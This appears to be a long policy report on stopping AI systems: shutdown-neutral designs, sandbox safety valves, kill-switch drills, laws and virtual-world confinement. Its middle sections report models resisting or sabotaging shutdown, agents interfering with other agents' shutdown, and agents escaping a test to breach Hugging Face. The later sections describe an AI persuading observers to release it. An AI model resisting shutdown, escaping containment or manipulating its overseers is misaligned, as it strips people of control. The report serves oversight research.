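The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent prefers better results to worse ones when its running time is the same, but has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. For example, a robot might be able to sort 100 boxes and stop at five o'clock, or sort 120 and stop at six. It has no preference between these options, and would still have none if either option included one more box. It therefore has no reason to give up any boxes to change when it stops.

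The main objection is that such an agent can make bad trades. The robot might swap 100 boxes by five for 120 by six, and then swap that for 90 by five. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends up with 10 fewer boxes. To avoid such losses, it might form preferences where it had none, including one about when to stop. Thornley answers that it could instead refuse any option worse than one it has already given up. It remains uncertain whether training can reliably produce such preferences in very capable systems. For nightly stops, developers would also have to decide whether a run ends at each stop or continues after the restart, because an agent could be neutral about the length of one run and still prefer to have more runs.

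The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of shutting down. According to Conitzer, they discuss offering it access to the off switch in exchange for completing tasks, and designing the setup so that it could use any dangerous abilities to reach the switch by itself. An AI that developed such abilities would then turn itself off before using them for anything else.

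The main objection is that the AI might do or threaten harm to make people shut it down. An AI whose goal is to stay off also has a reason to prevent the next scheduled restart. Its developers would have to give it the goal of reaching the next scheduled shutdown, with no preference about what happens afterwards.

Conitzer develops the idea into a safety valve. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work, which it pursues as long as it cannot reach the switch. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, with the switch outside the inner one but inside the outer one. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so any ability that would worry people should also be enough to reach the switch. For example, the developers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anybody visits it, and tell the AI about the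 page. If the AI gained free access to the web, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, it could get itself shut down immediately. This could stop an AI that suddenly became more capable between two scheduled shutdowns.

The developers would still have to make the inner sandbox weak enough to catch every dangerous ability, including ones they had not thought of. Conitzer's main worry about the people involved is that, once the valve had worked and the AI had stopped doing its job, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI. If they did this without studying what had happened, the valve would have achieved nothing, and competition between companies could encourage them to do it repeatedly. People might also come to depend on an AI for years before it found a way to turn itself off.

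A simpler proposal is a pledge to archive every retired system and restore it periodically, so that no shutdown is final. The main objection is that this protects the system's existence but not its goal. In the worked example, if operators retire an agent today and run it for one day a year from next year, it keeps only about 17 of its 10,000 units. It might also spend that day in isolation, unable to finish the work it was doing when it was retired. The agent also can't be sure that people will keep the promise, since companies go bankrupt and change their policies. The pledge should help more if models resist mainly because a shutdown seems final, and some experiments suggest that apparent finality does affect resistance.

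### How current models respond

In 2025 the research organisation Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Reports disagree about how often xAI's Grok 4 interfered under clearer instructions. Chin gives about 90%, while News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives 72% or 97%, depending on where the researchers placed the instruction.

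Most models complied with shutdown instructions in Palisade's updated tests, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. Models resisted more often when the researchers told them they would never run again. Palisade had no firm explanation, but suggested that training models to get the right answer may also teach them to work around obstacles. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most results for twelve of the models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

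Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office where the models' goals conflicted with human control. Most took some harmful action when the researchers had removed the better options. The researchers stressed that the situation was artificial and that they had not seen such behaviour in real use. Chin reports that Anthropic later reduced the rate of one such behaviour from 65% to 19% through training, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test.

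In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test under conditions closer to ordinary work. They inserted a request to stop at ten different points in recordings of AI agents doing programming work, then observed how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their real operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4% on a second and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Failing to comply meant postponing the stop, refusing it or continuing to work, which is milder than interfering with an off switch.

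The researchers also ran tests without signatures. In some, they planted a false request in the files the agent was reading, so stopping was the wrong response. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
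| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If shutdown requests are unsigned, a model that readily obeys its operator may also obey an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for real requests but also for most false ones, while Qwen ignored every false request and nearly half of the real ones. Signed requests largely solve this problem for the best models, so they would be a sensible part of any shutdown schedule. However, some models confirmed the signature and still carried on.

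One of the six requests imitated a scheduled shutdown. On Terminal-Bench 2 it had the highest failure rate, 6.4%, and the models that did not comply usually prioritized their task. However, the request consisted only of a shutdown signal and an instruction to stop immediately, with no timetable or mention of a restart. Models might respond better if they are told that the stop is routine.

Even very low failure rates matter when stops are frequent. Four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their tests on recordings of real developers' work. If those tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an AI stopped every night would have a 31% chance of failing to comply at least once in a year. The uncertainty is greater than this because the 3,000 tests reused the same 50 recordings.

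Groups of agents may be harder to stop than single ones. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) describes a study by the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, which Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) attributes to Hagendorff and his team. Across 17 models, agents interfered with the shutdown of another agent in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Both figures come from press coverage. The researchers had only asked the agents to explore their environment, so there was no unfinished task to protect, and the coffee argument does not easily explain the result.

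Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had described similar behaviour earlier in the year. Critics cited in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suspect that the models were imitating human social behaviour, and warn against interpreting it as loyalty. Agents that refuse to stop are a problem for their operator under either explanation, but which remedy will work depends partly on the cause. If models are imitating stories about death and rescue, changing how people present a shutdown may help more than changing what the agent stands to lose.

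The Stuttgart and Oxford results partly support this. According to etailment, interference increased when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part. An explicit ban reduced it but did not eliminate it. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably, and an unrelated task almost eliminated it. This favors periodic shutdown, which really is routine because it happens every night and always ends in a restart.

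Operators can also use shutdown mechanisms that work whether or not the agent agrees that it should stop, as Chin recommends. For a group of agents, this means that no agent should control the mechanism that stops the others.

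## Can a society that depends on AI switch it off regularly?

A shutdown mechanism that no agent can block solves only part of the problem, because hospitals, banks and power companies may rely on the AI it stops. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to restrict the most powerful AI, calls for procedures that would let companies and governments shut down a dangerous system quickly. It also calls for regular "fire drills" to check that the procedures work. Its example is a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for anyone who doesn't comply. It compares the drills to the test messages still sent over the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour.

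Two such stops a year total 10 minutes, so a service that never failed otherwise would be available 99.998% of the time. However, ControlAI's drill is meant to test whether an emergency stop would succeed. It is too short and too rare to clear accumulated errors or give inspectors time to work.

### What would a five-minute drill test?

Emergency equipment can break without anybody noticing, because nobody uses it. Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for chemical plants estimate this risk from how often they test them. Suppose hidden faults appear at a constant rate *λ* per year, and a test every *T* years finds and repairs all of them. A fault then goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the chance that the switch is broken when somebody needs it is roughly:

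P ≈ λ·T/2

Suppose a hidden fault appears once every five years on average, so *λ* is 0.2 per year. The switch is then broken 5% of the time with a drill every six months, and 0.8% of the time with a monthly drill. If nobody ever tests it, the chance that it is broken after five years is 63%. AI services may develop such faults faster than chemical plants do, since each new model or data centre could add something that the old procedure doesn't cover.

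The formula assumes that the drill reveals every fault. If it can reveal only half of them, the other half accumulate as if there were no drills, and after five years there is a 39% chance that at least one of these is present. For example, a company that has forgotten about a copy of its model on a rented server would honestly report that everything had stopped. Someone outside the company would have to check for remaining activity.

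A drill can also test the chain of command, but people may still fail to act even when the switch works and the danger is clear. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

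People may not know whose AI system to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A drill that begins with an order to a named company leaves out this search. A harder drill would begin with unexplained network traffic and require participants to work out whom to call.

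If everybody knows the date of a drill, companies can make sure the right engineers are at their desks, which they could not do in an emergency. But a surprise shutdown is more dangerous for users. One compromise is to announce the week but not the hour.

The drill would show less about fallbacks, the simpler and better understood systems that take over when the main one stops. Five minutes is enough to see whether a hospital's older scheduling software starts, but not whether it can handle a full day's patients. The drill would show even less about human skill, because most people could wait for the AI to come back. An accountant would have to do the accounts without AI if it stopped for a week, but not if it stopped for five minutes.

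### Stopping every service at once

The most direct method is for each provider to stop serving its own models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful systems run across many computers, so no single switch can turn them off. Companies are building layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour by AI agents, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

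Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that nearly all AI in use today runs in third-party data centres, so providers can switch most of it off. Stopping a model on somebody's own computer is harder, because the command has to reach the device and the user can try to disable the shutdown mechanism. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. A shutdown of "all advanced AI services" would therefore miss some advanced AI.

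In an emergency, a narrower stop is usually better. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes options that range from blocking a single internet address to disconnecting a whole data centre, and broader actions cause more collateral damage. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them and how to confirm that the stop worked. ControlAI's drill deliberately uses the broadest stop, so nobody has to choose between options.

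Chips could enforce a stop even if a provider refused. Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that AI chips contain a security module to enforce rules on their use. One such rule could require an operating licence that has to be renewed. An authority would sign each licence with a secret cryptographic key, and the module would check the signature and expiry date. The authority could then stop the chips by not issuing new licences.

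This method is slow unless the licences are short. If each one lasts 24 hours and renewals are spread evenly over the day, half of the chips are still running 12 hours after renewals stop. One-hour licences would stop every chip within an hour, but so would a two-hour failure at the licensing authority. For a five-minute drill, every licence would need the same five-minute gap, so each chip would need a clock that its owner could not alter.

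Thieves who obtained the signing key could keep their own chips running indefinitely. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed built-in kill switches in 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit. Chips already in use would also need replacing unless they had suitable security hardware, so it would be years before lapsing licences could support a universal drill.

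Cutting the electricity looks simpler, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that American authorities could not count on it. In their paper for Brown University, they found that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operators' control. They ranked it last among six responses:

1. The developer or the company using the AI detects the problem.
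2. They or their cloud provider disconnect the AI from networks and revoke its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre operator shuts down the building's computers.
5. Authorities compel network companies to disconnect the site.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the power.

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators can identify. In their scenario, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, creates unlisted credentials and sends its owner false logs. The original developer has no control over this copy. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the most realistic way to shut it down.

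Cutting the power may not stop the machines, even if officials can get a lawful order to do it. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Officials may also struggle to find the right building, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one and can be done at smaller, more numerous sites. Cutting the power is also unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can find it.

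Drills in which providers cooperate would not test any of this. Blacking out a data centre twice a year would be unwise, because other customers may share the building. Officials could instead rehearse on paper by finding the site that runs a given model, drafting the court order and calling the people who would have to carry it out. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

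### How often has a usable stop been missing?

Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms. Claude and Codex, AI models from rival companies, separately classified 1,400 incidents, and he settled their disagreements by rules he had set in advance. He excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

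A stop was available but unused in 340 of those 972 cases, and possible but absent in the other 632. In 506 of those 632, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel the stop. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology. The split was very different for agentic systems, a category in which Perez includes self-driving cars and robots.

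| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row provides little evidence about software agents. Of its 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The large share of legal gaps also depends on Perez's debatable choice to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a failure of law, although no reliable technology can screen them out beforehand. The two models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible. The database is skewed towards visible failures, since a stop that prevents harm may never make the news.

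Even so, the study suggests that drills could prepare people to use a stop they already have, as in the 340 cases. Drills would not help where nobody has the authority to act, unless the law requiring them also created that authority. In the 241 incidents where something stopped the system, it was an automatic technical cutoff in only 32 and a company, court, regulator or infrastructure provider in the rest.

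### What do the laws and bills require?

In late November 2026 the United States still had no federal law on stopping AI, and none of the main proposals was known to include a drill like ControlAI's.

| Proposal | Stage in late November 2026 | Power or duty to stop AI | Regular testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Companies keep the ability to slow or stop their systems, and Homeland Security can order them to use it | None in the sponsors' summary |
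| AI Emergency Button Act | Failed to get fast-track passage in the Senate | Developers install a switch and decide when to use it | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development | Audits, but no reported shutdown drill |
| California's recommendations | Awaiting legislation | State officials can order an immediate stop | Developers demonstrate that they can shut down, with no reported interval |

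The AI Kill Switch Act is the most specific federal proposal. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a duty to maintain the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut" AI systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing. An operator that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write detailed rules, and these could conceivably include tests.

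Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The bill might not have covered that breach, because it applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to third parties, and the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked for the Senate's unanimous consent to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul worried that the bill's broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected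 as another delay. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would give the government power over development that it could use if a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

California has come closest to asking for repeated tests of an off switch. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked experts whether state law should require a switch, with its effectiveness "independently verified on an ongoing basis", as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

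The experts' report, published in November, recommends letting officials stop a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. Developers could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut models down. One successful demonstration would not guarantee that the switch still worked a year later.

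Britain has export controls that could cover AI, but according to Mondaq their main purpose is to stop risky technology from leaving the country. An MP proposed amending forthcoming legislation to deal with AI that escapes human control. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that by 14 September the government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in its title expresses an obvious objection, that a British switch would not protect Britain from a system in the United States.

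Existing rules elsewhere are also limited. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop AI in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart.

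### What happened when AI services stopped

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT offers some early evidence. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It questioned the legal basis for training on personal data and objected that the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, on 28 April, after changing its privacy information and controls.

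In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using records of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website for sharing code. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Interest in tools that bypass internet restrictions also increased, so some of the recovery probably came from people getting around the ban.

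Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, complicates this result with data on more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Losing an AI tool therefore does not always reduce output. However, Italy lost only one chatbot, four months after its launch, before many organisations had rebuilt their work around such tools.

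The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is more recent, but people had had even less time to come to depend on them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with added filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

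Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government had issued the order because of a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter to block the method and restored access in stages. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

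Mondaq notes that Britain lost access to Fable without warning. This raised concern about relying on technology that a foreign government can withdraw by letter. But Fable had been public for only three days, and other models remained available. The case is therefore good evidence that one provider can withdraw a model worldwide, but weak evidence of what would happen if every provider did so at once.

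It also shows why a drill needs a rule for ending it. Stopping the models took far less time than agreeing on how to bring them back. If a provider discovers during a five-minute drill that one copy has not stopped, somebody must decide whether to restart the others on time or keep them off until engineers find the fault.

### What people forget when AI does the work

A fallback that relies on people works only if they can still do the job. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months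 after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or changes in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop, and three months is too short to show whether the decline would last.

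Those doctors still performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. If AI did cause the decline, even frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. A five-minute shutdown twice a year would do much less, and would usually be too short for a single colonoscopy. A hospital that wanted to protect this skill would probably have to set aside whole sessions without AI, measure how many adenomas each doctor found in them, and retrain doctors whose results had fallen.

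Aviation has dealt with the same problem for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even though they seldom used these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

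Practice at handling the controls is therefore not enough to preserve the judgment needed in an emergency. The study suggested that pilots kept more of this judgment if they actively followed the flight while the automation flew. This means people in other professions should work through some cases before they see the AI's answer. A bank could have its staff assess a sample of loan applications this way every week without switching the AI off.

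### Fallbacks and the cost of repeated stops

A company pays the full cost of its fallback, but much of the benefit goes to its customers and to other companies that depend on it. This is the main argument for making fallbacks mandatory in services where an interruption could endanger people. For many companies, the cheapest fallback would be a second AI supplier. That would have been enough in June 2026, when the order covered two models from one company, but it would fail if all advanced AI stopped at once.

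American hospitals normally run their emergency generators under load for at least 30 minutes every month, because a generator that has never carried a load may fail in a power cut. A similar rule could require hospitals to admit patients, check prescriptions and assign beds without AI for part of a day. Inspectors could then see whether staff knew the backup procedure and whether the older software could handle the work.

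Opponents of frequent stops can argue that stopping may itself hurt people. Perez contrasts an escalator, which is usually safe to stop at once, with a chemical plant, where operators have to shut down equipment in the right order. AI that controls such a plant needs time to hand over control safely. A stop on a known date also gives criminals a chance to attack while AI-based security tools are off. When AI services return, millions of users and waiting programs may reconnect at once and overload them.

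Exempting critical services would avoid some of these dangers, but it would leave the most important fallbacks untested. A hospital could instead keep its AI running in the background during the drill, with its output hidden from staff unless a patient was in danger. This would test the fallback and the staff, and the provider could test the shutdown mechanism separately on a few servers.

The formula for the best interval between restarts also works for drills. Here *c* is the cost of a drill, including the average damage from accidents it causes, and *F* is the cost of failing to stop a dangerous system. The rate *a* becomes *λ·E*, where *E* is the number of emergencies per year that require a stop:

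T = √(2c/(λ·E·F))

As an example, we can keep *λ* at 0.2 and assume that there is one emergency every 20 years and that a failed stop costs $100 billion. If a drill costs $100 million, the best interval between drills is about five months, close to ControlAI's six. The interval grows to about 17 months if a drill costs $1 billion, and shrinks to less than two months if it costs $10 million. Nobody knows the real values, especially the frequency of emergencies, but the best schedule depends strongly on how cheap and safe each drill can be made.

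Good fallbacks reduce the harm from a shutdown, so it makes sense to build them before the first national stop. Individual hospitals, banks and utilities could practise working without AI at different times, starting with less critical work, while providers tested their off switches on one region or group of servers. A simultaneous stop would still be necessary occasionally, because separate exercises cannot test whether the fallbacks work when everybody needs them at once.

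## What does it take to build an AI in a virtual world first?

An AI is easiest to switch off before anyone depends on it, so virtual-world development puts the main safety check at that point. Developers need a simulated world that reveals how the AI behaves and a way to decide when to release it.

### A world with no way out

In 2010, David Chalmers proposed starting an AI in a simulated environment where it can develop freely but cannot act on the real world. The developers write the laws of that environment so that no action inside it lets the AI escape. They then observe the AI's behaviour, and the processing behind it, in many different settings.

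If the AI proves benign, the developers remove the barriers in stages, and if not, they leave it in isolation. They first allow limited communication, and later give the AI machines to control in the real world and access to its own code. Chalmers thought that switching off a simulation full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, but the developers could slow the simulation's clock while they worked on other systems.

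He called this ideal a "leakproof singularity", where the singularity is a rapid succession of ever more intelligent machines. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about a talk he gave that year, reports that he considered it the most plausible route to very advanced AI and the safest. He was less hopeful in print because he had an objection to his own design.

An AI that nobody can observe is useless, but as soon as people observe it, information leaves the simulation and affects what they do. The same people decide whether to release it. If the AI knows they exist, it can try to influence their decision, for example by describing the diseases it could cure and the patients who will die while they hesitate. Even without sending messages, a very intelligent AI with access to human texts could work out how its observers think, and then behave in whatever way would persuade them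 to let it out.

Chalmers therefore added a second rule, that information must not leak in either. Developers should not talk to the AI or tell it about humanity, and they should avoid quirks in the simulated world that hint at a designer. He thought a system far more intelligent than people would almost certainly still escape if it wanted to. But he thought confinement could give people at least an initial period to observe earlier systems, and that starting in a virtual world was almost certainly safer than starting with an AI in a physical body.

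Computing power is another constraint, because simulating a whole physical world, including the AI's own brain, would require an enormous amount of it. Running the AI as a separate program alongside a world with simple physics, as video games do with their characters, takes less computing power. The AI would then find no trace of its own machinery in its world, which would make it harder for the AI to improve itself. Chalmers saw this as an advantage because people could study early systems without worrying about a sudden jump in intelligence.

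Another precaution is to nest one simulated world inside another, so that an AI that escapes the inner one is still confined. *Two paths to win the AGI transition* recommends nested virtual computers that detect an escape and automatically turn the simulation off. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, discussed nested worlds but doubted them.

One reason for doubt is that the layers may share a weakness. If each of three layers had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail only once in 1,000 attempts. But if the same team builds them all with the same software, a single flaw could open every layer, and the chance of escape might stay close to 10%.

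### Testing a design instead of raising an AI

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposed in 2012 to give the AI a detailed model of the real world and to rely on other safeguards. A learning program first builds this model by watching people and their surroundings. It takes no actions itself. Separate AI agents of human-level ability act in its place, and it records what follows. It then chooses the program *q* that maximises:

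P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

Here *h* is the record of actions and observations, *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce those observations in response to those actions, and |*q*| is the length of *q* in bits. Each additional bit divides the score by four, so a program 10 bits longer than its rival must give the observations about a million times the probability to get the same score.

The designers next run a proposed AI inside the model and look at the future it creates there. This is the future that the AI predicts will best satisfy its goal, so the designers can see what the goal entails. If they had told the AI to maximise wealth, for example, they could check what happened to people's health as it did so. Hibbard did not claim that the simulated future would be an accurate forecast.

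An AI that realized it was in a simulation might try to bribe its users by offering to act for them in the real world if they improved its score in the simulation. Hibbard's safeguards are meant to make this offer pointless. The AI's goal covers only events in the simulation, up to a fixed end time, and nobody looks at the results until the run is over, so by the time a user reads the offer, the AI has nothing left to gain. Hibbard did not consider these issues completely resolved, and he thought the greatest risk was that users would modify the system to act for them in the real world. He also left open how to do the calculation with realistic computing power.

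Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, from about 2022, returns to the idea of keeping the AI ignorant. It proposes simulated societies, or "simboxes", whose AI inhabitants live and die without learning that our world exists. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and the most complex would be a lifelike fantasy world. The inhabitants have no words for computation or simulation. They have magic instead of technology, so researchers can see whether an agent that has mastered a powerful spell uses it to help the others or to dominate them.

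Cannell argues that ignorance limits what even a brilliant mind can do. Someone with Einstein's gifts who grew up in a village in 400 BCE might have become a Plato at best, and more likely a farmer. He worries more about religion than about escape, because agents who expect a god to judge them have a selfish reason to behave well, which hides whether they care about anyone else. The designers would therefore have to write belief systems without such a judgment.

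Developers use these societies to compare AI designs, and most of the individual agents never leave the simulation. For a risky agent, perhaps only a score leaves. The developers then train the best design once more, outside the simulation. This raises the number of training runs from the *N* they would have needed anyway to *N* + 1, so Cannell thinks the extra cost can be quite low. But the final AI develops with different knowledge from the agents that passed the test, so it may not behave as they did.

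### What ignorance costs

The more an AI knows about the real world, the more useful it is and the better it can influence the people guarding it. The table compares the schemes with two alternatives, an oracle AI and the kind of AI agent that companies now sell. An oracle AI, the main subject of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's paper, answers questions but has little other ability to act. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an oracle talks with people, whereas an AI under test in his system does not.

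| Scheme | What the AI knows about the real world | What may cross the boundary | What use it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's leakproof world | As little as possible | Observations go out; nothing goes in on purpose before release | People can study it, and it can work for them after release |
| Cannell's simulated societies | Almost nothing | Often only a score goes out | Developers learn which design to train for real use |
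| Hibbard's test system | A detailed model of people and their surroundings | The model goes in; a finished recording comes out | Designers see what a goal would lead to |
| Oracle AI | Whatever it needs to answer | Questions go in; answers come out | It gives advice on real problems |
| Present-day AI agent | Much of what people have written | Tasks and human text go in; the trained model comes out | It does real work as soon as its developers release it |

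The AI in the first two rows cannot cure a disease it has never heard of, so companies have little commercial reason to keep it in a virtual world. The oracle could help find a cure, but every useful answer could also be an attempt to persuade people. Hibbard's scheme avoids some of this conflict by limiting when people see the results, but the AI still does no useful work for people.

The original idea fits language models badly because, by the time a simulation begins, it is too late to keep them ignorant of the outside world. A model first learns to predict text from books, websites and computer code. By the time its developers place it in a simulated environment, it has already read about computers, safety tests and human psychology, and probably about Chalmers's proposal too. Cannell advised against putting an AI that had "digested much of our internet" into a simbox. It might be difficult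 to contain, and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test.

Developers could filter the training text first, but this would be expensive. Using only writing from before 1900 would exclude information about computers but still include a great deal about deceit and persuasion. The resulting model would also be useless for programming or modern medicine, which customers pay for. Restarting a model doesn't erase what it learned in training either, because that is stored in its weights. The only part of Chalmers's design that still works with language models is the limit on what they can do, which depends on a secure boundary.

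### Why developers use simulations now

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies used simulated environments mainly to make their agents more capable. A coding agent, for example, practises on copies of software projects. Developers give it a bug to fix, run automatic tests on its solution and reward it if the tests pass. Other environments imitate online shops, office programs or company networks. Developers can run thousands of copies of an environment at once, and an agent's mistakes there don't harm customers.

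AI can also generate the worlds. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates a three-dimensional environment from a written description and updates it in real time as a person or an AI agent moves around. At launch, an environment stayed consistent for only a few minutes. DeepMind presented Genie 3 partly as a way to give agents an unlimited variety of places to train.

Training an AI in a virtual world may leave people less time to adjust, because the AI can get a lot of practice before anyone outside the company sees it. Such training gives people more time only if the developers' observations can delay the release. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of recommended practices, lists simulation before deployment as a cost-effective way to find ethical problems, but warns that no simulation can represent everything a system will do in the real world.

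The boundary can fail too, as it did before the Hugging Face breach. Developers who want realistic practice often give agents real software tools and sometimes a connection to outside computers, and each is a possible way out.

### From simulated streets to real ones

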